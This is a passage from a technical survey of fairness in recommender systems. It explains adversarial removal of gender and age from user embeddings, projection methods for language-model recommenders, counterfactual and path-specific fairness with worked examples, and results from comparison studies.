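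*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2021) measured how well users' gender could be predicted from their embeddings on MovieLens 1M. The AUC was 0.66 for embeddings from matrix factorisation and 0.70 for those from a more accurate model that learns from the network of users and films. Leaving out the user's own embedding did not prevent this, because the average embedding of the films a user had rated still gave AUCs of 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models.

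Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) note in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* that recommenders built on language models can also use names and pronouns to infer gender or age.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training involves three parts. The *encoder* turns a user's history into an embedding $z$, the *decoder* turns $z$ into a score for each item, and the adversary turns $z$ into a probability for each group. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the recommendation error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's true group. The objective is

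$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises this quantity by guessing well. The encoder minimises it by keeping recommendations accurate while making the adversary guess badly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. One update has four steps:

1. The encoder computes the embedding, and the decoder's scores determine $L_{\text{rec}}$.
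2. The adversary guesses the group from the same embedding, which determines $L_{\text{adv}}$.
3. The adversary's parameters $\omega$ change to reduce its error: $\omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta\,\nabla_\omega L_{\text{adv}}$.
4. The encoder's parameters $\theta$ change to reduce the recommendation error and raise the adversary's: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}})$. The decoder changes to reduce $L_{\text{rec}}$ alone.

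Suppose a woman's embedding is the single number $z = 1$, and the adversary puts the probability of "woman" at $1/(1+e^{-z})$, or 0.73. Raising $z$ would reduce the adversary's error at a rate of 0.27 per unit. Suppose it would also reduce the recommendation error at a rate of 0.10, so ordinary training would raise $z$. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is −0.10 + 0.27 = 0.17, so training lowers $z$ and gives up some accuracy to hide her gender. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the gradient is about −0.05, so $z$ still rises, but more slowly.

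A *gradient reversal layer* lets standard software make all these changes in one pass. The layer sits between the embedding and the adversary. It passes $z$ forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient going back to the encoder by $-\lambda$. *FedAU2* (2025) uses this layer in federated recommenders, which train without collecting users' histories in one place.

Other systems alternate between training the adversary and training the recommender. In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) updated the adversary five times for every update of the recommender, because otherwise the adversary gave the recommender too weak a signal.

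They also state a theoretical guarantee that the embedding will contain no information about the attribute if both models are powerful enough, the adversary always reaches its best performance, and $\lambda$ grows without limit. Scores that depend on the user only through the embedding then satisfy independence. But giving every user the same embedding would also meet this condition, so a useful system has to use a finite $\lambda$ and accept weaker protection.

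Some papers use "adversarial" in a different sense. The method in *Automatic Feature Fairness in Recommendation via Adversaries* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) adds small disturbances to embeddings during training so that the model performs better on rare features, but it does not hide users' groups.

### Filters, graphs and autoencoders

Bose and Hamilton wanted a system that could respond to a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Training a separate model for every combination of attributes would be impractical, so they train one filter per attribute. Each filter is a small network that takes in an embedding and outputs a version with that attribute removed. For a chosen set of attributes $S$, the system averages the filters' outputs:

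$$z_u = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k(e_u)$$

where $e_u$ is the user's original embedding. Training includes or omits each attribute at random, so that the filters learn to work in combination. On data from the discussion site Reddit with ten attributes, combinations absent from training leaked only slightly more, with an AUC 0.025 higher. Li and co-authors later used adversarially trained filters to pursue counterfactual fairness.

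Wu and colleagues' method, FairGo, also addresses leakage through the items a user has rated. It filters the embeddings of both users and items, and the adversary has to guess the group from the user's filtered embedding and from a weighted average of the items' filtered embeddings:

$$p_u = \frac{\sum_v r_{uv}\, f_v}{\sum_v r_{uv}}$$

Here $f_v$ is the filtered embedding of item $v$, and $r_{uv}$ is user $u$'s rating of it. FairGo can start from the embeddings of any trained recommender.

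*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) added an adversary to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a user's history into a probability distribution and draws the embedding from it. The researchers used the Last.fm dataset from Melchiorre and colleagues' study, repeated women's histories to balance the training data, and tested only on people who were not in that data. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) used separate adversaries for gender and age.

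The table shows how well an attacker could recover gender before and after treatment. Lower rating error and higher NDCG are better. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy (explained below) of 0.5.

| Method | Data | Recovery of gender | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and Hamilton | MovieLens | AUC 0.712 → 0.511 | Error 0.865 → 1.01 |
| FairGo | MovieLens | AUC 0.704 → 0.504 | Error 0.856 → 0.907 |
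| FairGo | Last.fm | AUC 0.570 → 0.535 | Error 0.703 → 0.707 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | MovieLens | Balanced accuracy 0.707 → 0.572 | NDCG 0.621 → 0.593 |
| Ganhör and colleagues | Last.fm | Balanced accuracy 0.717 → 0.609 | NDCG 0.211 → 0.206 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | MovieLens | Balanced accuracy 0.698 → 0.571 | NDCG 0.627 → 0.612 |
| Escobedo and colleagues | Last.fm | Balanced accuracy 0.670 → 0.528 | NDCG 0.475 → 0.459 |

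Bose and Hamilton put the loss of accuracy at roughly 10%, but their MovieLens figures amount to a 17% rise in error. Their filters may remove more than the intended attribute. A model trained to hide only age also lowered the AUC for predicting gender to 0.541. This could be because age and gender are correlated, or because the model lost information about users' tastes in general, which would fit the large rise in error.

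For the autoencoder, much of the loss in recommendation quality comes from the length of training. Ganhör and colleagues chose the version whose adversary performed worst, which usually came near the end of training, after recommendation quality had peaked. An ordinary autoencoder trained to the last round had an NDCG of 0.591 on MovieLens, about the same as the adversarial version. The longer training therefore lowered NDCG by about 4.5%, and the adversary itself had almost no further effect.

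### Evening out scores between item groups

Adversarial training can also be applied to items. *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Caverlee, 2021) describes an adversary that predicts an item's group using only the recommender's score for that item. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the groups' scores have the same distribution.

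Equal score distributions don't guarantee equal rankings, because a score of 4 may rank first for one user and thirtieth for another. The method therefore also pushes every user's scores towards the same bell curve.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on six film genres in MovieLens. With an ordinary recommender, a science-fiction film that a user had not yet rated had a 1.9% chance of reaching the user's top fifteen, compared with 0.5% for a horror film. The method reduced the standard deviation of these chances across genres, divided by their mean, from 0.406 to 0.094. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.152 to 0.144.

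They also compared the adversary with a mean-matching penalty on two genres. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the genres' score distributions was 0.056 with neither method, 0.028 with the penalty and 0.016 with the adversary. The adversary probably did better because it can also learn to detect differences in spread, which mean matching ignores. The groups in these tests were genres, cuisines and product categories, so the results are weak evidence about items from different social groups.

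### Language-model recommenders

*Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) reports similar leakage in a film recommender built on a small Llama model. Before debiasing, the attacker's AUC was 21.9 percentage points from chance for gender, 19.1 for age and 12.4 for occupation.

They regard adversarial training as unstable and remove the attribute by *projection* instead. A simple classifier learns a direction $w$ in the embedding space that separates the groups, and the system subtracts the part of each embedding $h$ that lies along it:

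$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If $w = (1, 0)$, the embedding (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The procedure then trains another classifier on the resulting embeddings and repeats the subtraction until the classifier can no longer predict the user's group. Extra non-linear features help the procedure find information that a simple classifier would miss.

Projection reduced the gender leakage to 0.9 points, compared with 4.2 for UP5, an adversarial method. The right film ranked first among 100 candidates 58.0% of the time without treatment, 39.7% with projection and 26.8% with UP5. UP5 runs on a different recommender, so its lower accuracy cannot be attributed to the adversary alone. When Cui and colleagues removed all three attributes and added components trained to restore useful information, accuracy recovered to 56.1%, with an average leakage of 0.17 points.

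People who cannot alter a language model's parameters can still change its prompt. Rotar and colleagues found that instructing three language models to be fair improved fairness by up to 74% with comparable recommendation quality, but sometimes promoted particular groups too much. Such an instruction does not remove the user's group from the model's internal representation. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compares that representation with the model's recommendations by changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman" and measuring how far each shifts.

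### Does a failed adversary mean the group is hidden?

The training adversary's accuracy is a poor measure of whether group information has been removed. In Ganhör and colleagues' MovieLens experiment, its balanced accuracy fell close to 0.5 at higher values of $\lambda$, but fresh attackers trained on the frozen model consistently did better. The encoder is trained only against the current adversary, so it can lower that adversary's accuracy by storing the same information in a form the adversary doesn't detect. A fresh attacker can learn to detect that form because the embeddings no longer change.

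How well an attacker can infer a user's group also depends on the type of classifier it uses. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, which have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. A linear classifier does no better than chance, while a small neural network can separate the groups perfectly. Wu and colleagues tested FairGo with a linear classifier, so its AUC of 0.504 does not rule out leakage that a nonlinear classifier could detect.

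Plain accuracy can mislead in either direction. Men are about 72% of the users in MovieLens 1M, so always guessing "man" is right 72% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of each group that the attacker identifies correctly:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{women identified}}{\text{all women}} + \frac{\text{men identified}}{\text{all men}}\right)$$

On Ganhör and colleagues' untreated model, the attacker guessed gender correctly 69.2% of the time, which is worse than always guessing "man". But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on women and on men, was 0.707, while always guessing "man" scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. These figures imply that the attacker identified about 74% of the women and 67% of the men, so the embeddings contained a good deal of information about gender.

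In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) doubt the near-perfect results that some researchers report. A model tested on the same users it trained on can learn to hide those users' groups without learning to hide anyone else's. An attacker that has memorised its training data may also do no better than chance on new users, which looks like successful removal. When Vassøy and colleagues tested only new users, an attacker could still predict both gender and age from their best model with an AUC of about 0.6.

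That leakage may not affect what people see. The researchers also tried to predict each user's group from their top 40 recommendations, using either a neural network or the typical share of minority users in the recommended films' audiences. On MovieLens, both methods approached chance while the AUC for predicting group from the embeddings was still about 0.6. Reducing leakage further could therefore make recommendations worse without making the groups' lists more alike. Models with the same leakage also differed in how accurately group could be predicted from their lists, so a developer needs to test the lists as well as the embeddings.

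Even a system that ignores gender can produce different lists for women and men. If most women have already seen a popular film and most men have not, a recommender that suggests popular unseen films will suggest it mainly to men.

### Small groups make weak adversaries

An adversary needs examples of each group, so it tends to work worst for the groups with the least data. MovieLens 1M divides 6,040 users among 21 occupations, an average of 288 each. Wu and colleagues found that their results for occupation varied widely, and suspect the adversary was hard to train on so few people.

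Unequal group sizes also weaken the adversary's effect on the encoder. An adversary that learns nothing from the embedding can still use each group's share of users as its predicted probability. Its average cross-entropy loss is then 0.69 if the two groups are equal, 0.33 if the minority is 10% of users and 0.06 if it is 1%. Leaked information can reduce the loss by at most this amount, so this is also the most the encoder can gain by hiding the group. A value of $\lambda$ that works for two equal groups may therefore have little effect when one group is tiny.

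Escobedo and colleagues compensate by giving women's examples more weight in the adversary's error, which restores the maximum to 0.69. Like re-balancing, this weighting adds no new information. On MovieLens, the standard deviation of the attacker's balanced accuracy across test splits rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points after treatment.

The classifiers used to test whether recommendations reveal a user's group also have too few minority users to learn from. In Vassøy and colleagues' simulations with 4,000 users, these neural classifiers became unreliable when the minority was less than about 22.5% of users, with scores starting near 0.5. A developer could mistake such a low score for a sign that the recommender is fair.

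### A hidden group can still be badly served

In the 90/10 film example, predicting each group's own rating makes no errors but reveals exactly which group each user belongs to. A strong enough adversary would push the model back towards predicting 3.8 for everyone, which reveals nothing about a user's group but serves the minority badly. Adversarial training could therefore create the quality gap it was meant to prevent.

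It is hard to judge from overall quality scores whether this happens in practice. Ganhör and colleagues reported NDCG for all users together and left the effect on particular groups for future work. They also note that the method doesn't directly consider how users perceive bias in their recommendations.

As with independence, the case for hiding a user's group is stronger for jobs than for films. Vassøy and colleagues point out that many occupations once held mostly by one gender are now more balanced, so career data may exaggerate differences in what people want. They suggest that equal recommendation quality may be a better goal where differences in taste are stable. Women's higher ratings of musicals in MovieLens may be one such difference.

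*Conditional removal* tries to hide the group without erasing such tastes. Raj and colleagues give the adversary both the embedding $z$ and the true interaction $y$, which records whether the user chose a particular item. Its error becomes

$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\log D(a \mid z, y)$$

where $D$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to the user's true group $a$. If choosing a musical makes it more likely that the user is a woman, the adversary already knows this from $y$. The encoder gains nothing by hiding that choice and has to hide only what else the embedding reveals.

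The formula gives genuine preferences some protection, but not the guarantee that Raj and colleagues claim. Each comparison tells the adversary about only one item, while the embedding reflects the user's whole history. If someone chose one musical, the embedding reveals more about their interest in other musicals than that choice does, so training still pushes the encoder to hide some of that interest.

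Zhu and colleagues use a simpler condition for items. Their adversary is given only the scores of items that users chose. A genre can therefore be recommended more often if more people want it, but a film's genre should not affect how likely it is to be recommended to the people who want it. On MovieLens, the disparity between genres fell from 0.189 to 0.052, and accuracy rose slightly. On Amazon data, the disparity fell from 0.622 to 0.358 and accuracy dropped by 9.8%, perhaps because few customers bought from more than one product category.

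Another option is to let each user decide, as Bose and Hamilton's filters do. One user can keep gender-linked recommendations while another asks the system to ignore gender, age or both. Bose and Hamilton warn that requests may differ between groups. For example, if women ask for fairness more often than men, women would bear more of the loss in accuracy.

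## Would the recommendations change if the user belonged to another group?

Counterfactual fairness concerns what a particular user would be recommended if they belonged to another group, such as what one woman would see if she were a man. Removing every statistical trace of gender from an embedding is not enough to determine this. It also requires a model of what group membership influences, and much of the difficulty is in justifying that model.

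### Causal graphs and the definition

In a *causal graph*, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give the example of a chain in which a user's features influence their preferences, which in turn influence their clicks. In a fork, one variable influences two others. For example, an item's quality can raise both its price and its appeal, so someone who overlooks quality may conclude that shoppers enjoy paying more. A common cause like quality is called a *confounder*.

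The arrows show only which variables influence which. *Structural equations* also specify how strongly, by calculating each variable from its direct causes and from background traits that nothing else in the model influences.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, used such models to define fairness for predictions about people, for example in lending or insurance. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person in group $a$ with recorded features $x$,

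$$P(\hat Y_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat Y_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. Here $\hat Y_a$ is the prediction for the person as they are. $\hat Y_{a'}$ is the one they would receive if their group were $a'$ and everything that depends on the group changed accordingly, while their background traits stayed the same. Both sides describe the same person.

Suppose that the number of musicals someone watches in a year is

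$$M = T + 2W$$

where $T$ is a personal taste that gender does not influence, and $W$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Dana, a woman, watched seven musicals. Calculating what she would have watched as a man takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden trait. Since 7 = $T$ + 2, Dana's taste is 5.
2. Change the group. Set $W$ to 0 and leave $T$ at 5.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group. Dana would have watched 5 + 0 = 5 musicals.

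| Dana's score for musicals | As a woman | Had she been a man | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on musicals watched | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Based on inferred taste | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Only the second score is counterfactually fair. Calculating it requires Dana's gender, because seven musicals imply a taste of 5 for a woman and 7 for a man. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more likely than anyone else to have accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges people of that race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to an ordinary regression on car colour makes it counterfactually fair.

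Oddly, this definition can also give different scores to people with the same viewing record. A man who watched seven musicals gets a 7, while Dana, who also watched seven, gets a 5. Kusner and colleagues see no contradiction, because their definition compares Dana's score with the one she would get if she belonged to another group, not with the score of a man who has the same record.

Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that group membership does not influence. Few recorded features qualify. An analyst can instead assume a hidden trait and estimate it from the records, or subtract the group's effect from each record, as in the example of musicals. The team tried both on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without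 race and sex, 0.918 after subtracting their effects, and 0.929 with an estimated hidden trait called "knowledge". The researchers believe first-year grades are biased by race and sex, so some of the extra error may come from no longer reproducing that bias.

### Letting users choose what to disregard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, adapted the definition to lists of recommendations. Each user selects the attributes that should not affect their list. Let $z$ be the user's actual value of the selected attributes, and let $x$ describe the features that these attributes do not influence. If $L_{z'}$ is the list the user would receive with the value $z'$ instead, the condition is

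$$P(L_{z'} = \ell \mid x, z) = P(L_{z} = \ell \mid x, z)$$

for every possible list $\ell$ and every other value $z'$. Their causal graph is a chain. Gender influences what a person watches, the viewing history determines the embedding, the embedding determines the scores, and the scores determine the list. Gender can reach the list only through the embedding, so Li and colleagues argue that making the embedding independent of gender is sufficient. Nobody then has to estimate how gender affects the viewing of each film.

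This shortcut works because Li and colleagues' condition is weaker than Kusner and colleagues' original definition. Under the original, an analyst infers a person's hidden traits from everything on record, which here would include the viewing history. Li and colleagues' condition uses only the features that gender does not influence, which excludes the history. It therefore compares the distribution of lists among everyone who shares those features, not each person's own list. Suppose that half of women and half of men prefer comedies, the rest prefer thrillers, and everyone would have the opposite preference if they were the other gender. An embedding that records this preference is independent of gender. If everyone's gender were switched, half of each group would still get comedies, so the weaker condition would hold, but every individual's list would change.

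To achieve independence, Li and colleagues train filters against adversaries. Their "combined" method has one filter per attribute and averages the outputs, as Bose and Hamilton did. Their "separate" method has one filter for every combination of attributes, so three attributes require 7 filters and ten require 1,023. Both methods update the adversaries ten times for each update of the recommender.

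The table gives results on MovieLens for a matrix factorisation model whose NDCG was 0.496 without filters. Each user's list had five films, chosen from the held-back film and 100 random films the user had not rated.

| Attribute | Attacker's AUC, no filter | AUC, separate | AUC, combined | NDCG, separate | NDCG, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.787 | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
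| Age | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| Occupation | 0.606 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.475 | 0.467 |

The separate method hid each attribute slightly better and reduced accuracy less when users selected only one. The combined method was more accurate for pairs of attributes, scoring 0.474 for gender and occupation together, higher than its score for gender alone. Li and colleagues explain that joint training makes the gender filter remove some information about age as well, so a user who selects only gender loses more information than they asked to.

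The attackers measure independence, so they would not detect a system like the one with comedies and thrillers, in which each person's list depends on their gender but the groups' lists look alike. The NDCG figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether women or men lost more accuracy.

A later method, from *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* (2024), learns an embedding for each attribute and a separate one with the attributes removed, then combines them according to the user's choice.

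### Blocking only the unfair routes

Dana's fair score leaves out two of the musicals she watched. That makes sense if an earlier recommender pushed musicals at women, but it makes her recommendations worse if women watch more musicals because they enjoy them. *Path-specific fairness* separates the ways gender can affect a recommendation and blocks only the unfair ones.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give the example of race. Recommendations that follow a racial stereotype can offend, but race is also connected with culture, and few people would object to a shop that recommends chopsticks to East Asian customers. The researchers divide the influence of an attribute between two hidden variables, one for the fair part and one for the unfair part. Let $R(s, s')$ be a user's expected behaviour when the attribute has the value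 $s$ along the fair route and $s'$ along the unfair ones. For a user whose actual value is $s$, the *path-specific bias* is

$$R(s, s') - R(s, s)$$

In the musicals example, suppose that enjoyment accounts for 1.5 of the two extra musicals and past promotion for the other 0.5. Switching Dana's gender along the unfair route alone gives a path-specific score of 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 musicals, so the bias is 6.5 − 7 = −0.5. The ordinary counterfactual score is 5.

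Zhu and colleagues show that making the whole embedding independent of the attribute also eliminates this bias, but removes the fair influences too. Their method makes the smallest change that removes the bias, and they report that it was effective on semi-simulated and real data.

Someone still has to decide which influences are fair. Zhu and colleagues treat every influence as unfair unless the fair variable accounts for it. Their system learns to tell the two apart from items that a small number of users have reported as unfair recommendations, then extends the pattern to everyone else. These reports are lopsided evidence, because people can report an offensive suggestion but not a job advertisement they never saw.

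### Counterfactual data augmentation

Another approach is to change the data. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Ma and colleagues that generates a version of the data with the attribute changed, then trains the model to represent the real and altered versions similarly. The fake clicks of Chen, Hong and colleagues, described earlier, also fill in behaviour from the other group, but they copy similar preferences across groups without a causal model of what a given person would have done as a member of that group.

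*Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) uses "counterfactual" to describe a change in users' recorded interactions rather than in their group. The method looks for the smallest set of extra interactions that would have closed the gap in recommendation quality between groups, and adds them only to users in the worse-served group. The same trained model then makes recommendations from the enlarged record.

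The table shows how the basic version changed the gap between women and men for three recommenders that learn from the network of users and items.

| Recommender | MovieLens | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| GCMC | +14.5% | −93.7% |
| LightGCN | −100.0% | +164.3% |
| NGCF | +6.9% | −0.7% |

The method closed LightGCN's gap on one dataset and more than doubled it on the other. Both results were measured on the same held-back interactions that guided the choice of additions, so they should make the method look better than it is. One possible reason for the failures is that the search has to use a smooth approximation of NDCG, because NDCG itself jumps whenever two items swap places.

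Adding interactions more selectively helped on MovieLens. Boratto and colleagues added them only for users whose top ten contained nothing relevant, and only with items that the worse-served group especially liked. The gender gap shrank by 54% for GCMC, 88% for LightGCN and 100% for NGCF. Where the gap narrowed, the better-served group's NDCG hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from giving that group worse recommendations. On Last.fm, the same restriction changed the gender gaps by less than 4%.

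### Changing one word in a prompt

A researcher can easily test a recommender built on a language model by giving it the same viewing history twice, once describing the user as male and once as female, and comparing the lists.

*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, the 2026 study of a fine-tuned Llama model, includes this test on MovieLens. It measures the overlap between two recommendation lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share nine films score 9/11, or 0.82.

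| Change to the prompt | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| "Male" to "female" | 0.811 |
| Under 35 to 35 or over | 0.841 |
| No gender to a stated gender | 0.831 |
| No age to a stated age | 0.820 |
| Rewording the request | 0.749 |

Switching the user's stated gender or age replaced roughly one film in ten. Rewording the request without mentioning either changed the lists more, but the comparison is imperfect. The rewording result comes from a related version of the model with differently formatted film titles, and rewording alters more of the text than a label does. A closer control would add an irrelevant label of similar length, such as "left-handed", and measure how much that alone changes the list.

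Stating a gender also changed the recommendations more for one gender than for the other. The overlap with the unlabelled list differed by 0.052 between the genders, but by only 0.002 between the age groups. Perhaps the model defaults to one gender when the prompt gives none. Training the model on facts about films reduced the gender difference to 0.029 but raised the age difference to 0.012.

The researchers caution that such differences alone are not evidence of discrimination. The test also differs from the counterfactual definition because it leaves the viewing history unchanged. If Dana had been a man, she would have watched five musicals, but the altered prompt describes a man who watched seven.

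A prompt test measures only the direct effect of the label, so it can mislead in both directions. A model that ignores the label and counts musicals watched passes the test, although its score for Dana is counterfactually unfair. A model that correctly infers taste fails, because seven musicals imply a taste of 5 under one label and 7 under the other. The test resembles experiments in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names. Kusner and colleagues regard those experiments as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

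### Can anyone check the causal model?

Dana's counterfactual depends on the equation $M = T + 2W$, and viewing records cannot confirm it. Suppose that men watch 4, 5 or 6 musicals a year in equal numbers, and women watch 6, 7 or 8. Here are two models that fit these records perfectly:

| Musicals a woman watched | As a man, if gender adds 2 for everyone | As a man, if gender also reverses the order |
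|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 |

Subtracting 2 from women's totals gives a counterfactually fair score under the first model. It does not under the second, where a woman who watched eight musicals scores 6 but would have scored 4 as a man. Complete reversal is far-fetched, but a milder version is plausible if the same upbringing draws some women to musicals and puts others off.

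More data would not settle the question, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data, and say that analysts should treat them as provisional conjectures. Gao and colleagues note that analysts may also have no prior knowledge of the causal relationships in their data, and that algorithms for discovering them traditionally rely on extra assumptions.

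One response, developed by Kusner's group in a separate paper, is to require approximate fairness under several rival models at once. Exact fairness under both models in the table would be too strict to be useful. Under the first model, a woman who watched eight musicals would need the same score as a man who watched six, and under the second, the same score as a man who watched four. Men who watched four and men who watched six would therefore need identical scores.

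### Is it demographic parity under another name?

Subtracting 2 from women's totals leaves both groups with scores of 4, 5 and 6 in equal numbers. The adjusted scores therefore satisfy demographic parity, in the sense that they are independent of gender. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a model that satisfies either counterfactual fairness or demographic parity nearly always satisfies the other, and they offer a proof in each direction.

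The first starts from a counterfactually fair prediction. If it depends only on hidden traits, and those traits have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too. The second starts from any prediction that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter declare this prediction to be the hidden trait. A system that outputs the trait is counterfactually fair because, by construction, the trait doesn't depend on the group. In the example of musicals, this means choosing the first model in the table because it suits the score.

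In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) accepts the first argument for the simplest kind of causal model and rejects the second. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, objects that calling a number a hidden trait does not make it a cause. His counterexample is a more general form of the table. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between what people would do in one group and what the same people would do in the other. It is 1 in the table's first model and −1 in the second. The data cannot determine $\rho$, and a score that satisfies demographic parity can be counterfactually fair for one value of $\rho$ and unfair for another.

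Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of Silva's objection. They say their result applies when the analyst can choose the causal model, and they cite an earlier theorem that parity is not enough once the model is fixed. The disagreement is therefore more about whether an analyst may choose the model to fit the prediction than about the mathematics. Silva has the better case on the definition, because a causal model chosen this way provides no information about what would have happened to anyone.

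In Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments, two simple corrections for parity did better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, speed and measured fairness. One of the corrections shifts and rescales each group's scores, as Kamishima and Akaho did. Silva replies that one of the three algorithms was not the original method, because it only left out the protected attributes, and that poor results from a wrong causal model do not count against the definition of counterfactual fairness. But this reply does not help much if a developer cannot tell whether the model is wrong. When researchers check a recommender only with attackers, as Li and colleagues did, they have evidence about parity, and their claim of counterfactual fairness rests on their assumptions.

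Because of this link with parity, the ordinary definition of counterfactual fairness can also share parity's faults. In the well-known case of graduate admission at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case. Counterfactual fairness would therefore require equal overall admission rates, even if each department treated women and men alike. A path-specific version could allow differences that arise through choice of department.

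### Does it make sense to change someone's race or gender?

Some philosophers doubt that the question has an answer. Rosenblatt and Witter report that Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) concluded that counterfactual fairness may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories, because some categories may not allow this kind of hypothetical change. Race, for instance, combines ancestry, appearance, upbringing and how other people treat someone. It is not obvious how someone could differ in all of these ways and still be the same person.

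Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible although nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, because the claim that discrimination is real depends on their being causes. Silva also rejects the argument that race is too complex to be a cause, calling it an "old favorite zombie".

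These replies defend the idea that race and gender have effects, but they do less to identify what stays the same when the group changes. The definition holds fixed only what the group did not cause, which in Dana's case was her taste, $T$. If growing up as a boy would have changed her taste in films, then $T$ is not a background trait, and subtracting 2 does not recover one. Path-specific methods have the same difficulty, because they have to separate the tastes that someone's upbringing gave them from the stereotypes that came with it. A narrower counterfactual is easier to defend, namely what this site would have shown her if it had classified her as a man. It has a clear meaning and researchers can test it directly, but it leaves out everything that happened before she reached the site.

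Silva raises another objection that holds even if everyone agrees on the causal model. A business owner who faces prejudice from local customers may be as capable as any other loan applicant, and a counterfactually fair score would reflect that. But the prejudice still makes the business more likely to fail, and if it does, the owner is left with the debt. Silva argues that lenders and governments should share more of that risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks.

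## Which approach does best in side-by-side tests, and what does it cost?

No family of methods consistently performs best, and few tests compare them on equal terms. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), methods that act during training typically balance accuracy and fairness best, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FairDiverse*, say researchers typically consider re-ranking the most effective approach.

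### The 2022 reproduction

Boratto and colleagues collected 15 papers from leading conferences and journals, each proposing a way to treat users more fairly, and tried to run every method, succeeding with eight. Only two of those eight papers linked to complete, working code. For most of the others, the team had to write to the authors.

They tested the eight methods on MovieLens 1M and on a small Last.fm dataset, by gender and by age. They ran each method on the base models its inventors had used, with and without the fairness step. The table gives some results for gender on MovieLens, where every model without the fairness step gave women worse recommendations than men. Score dependence is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the distributions of predicted scores for women and men.

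| Method and base model | Quality, before → after | Gap between women and men | Score dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling users (nearest neighbours, items) | NDCG 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 |
| Re-ranking by Li and colleagues (matrix factorisation) | NDCG 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.006 |
| Penalty for unbalanced neighbours (SLIM) | NDCG 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |
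| Distribution-matching penalty (matrix factorisation) | Error 0.863 → 0.870 | 0.029 → 0.046 | 0.056 → 0.032 |
| Antidote data (matrix factorisation) | Error 0.894 → 0.890 | 0.034 → 0.034 | 0.035 → 0.033 |
| FairGo's adversary (graph network) | Error 0.895 → 0.892 | 0.038 → 0.034 | 0.048 → 0.045 |

Neither average quality nor unfairness changed much in most of the tests. Only a few methods reduced unfairness substantially, and they rarely did so on both measures.

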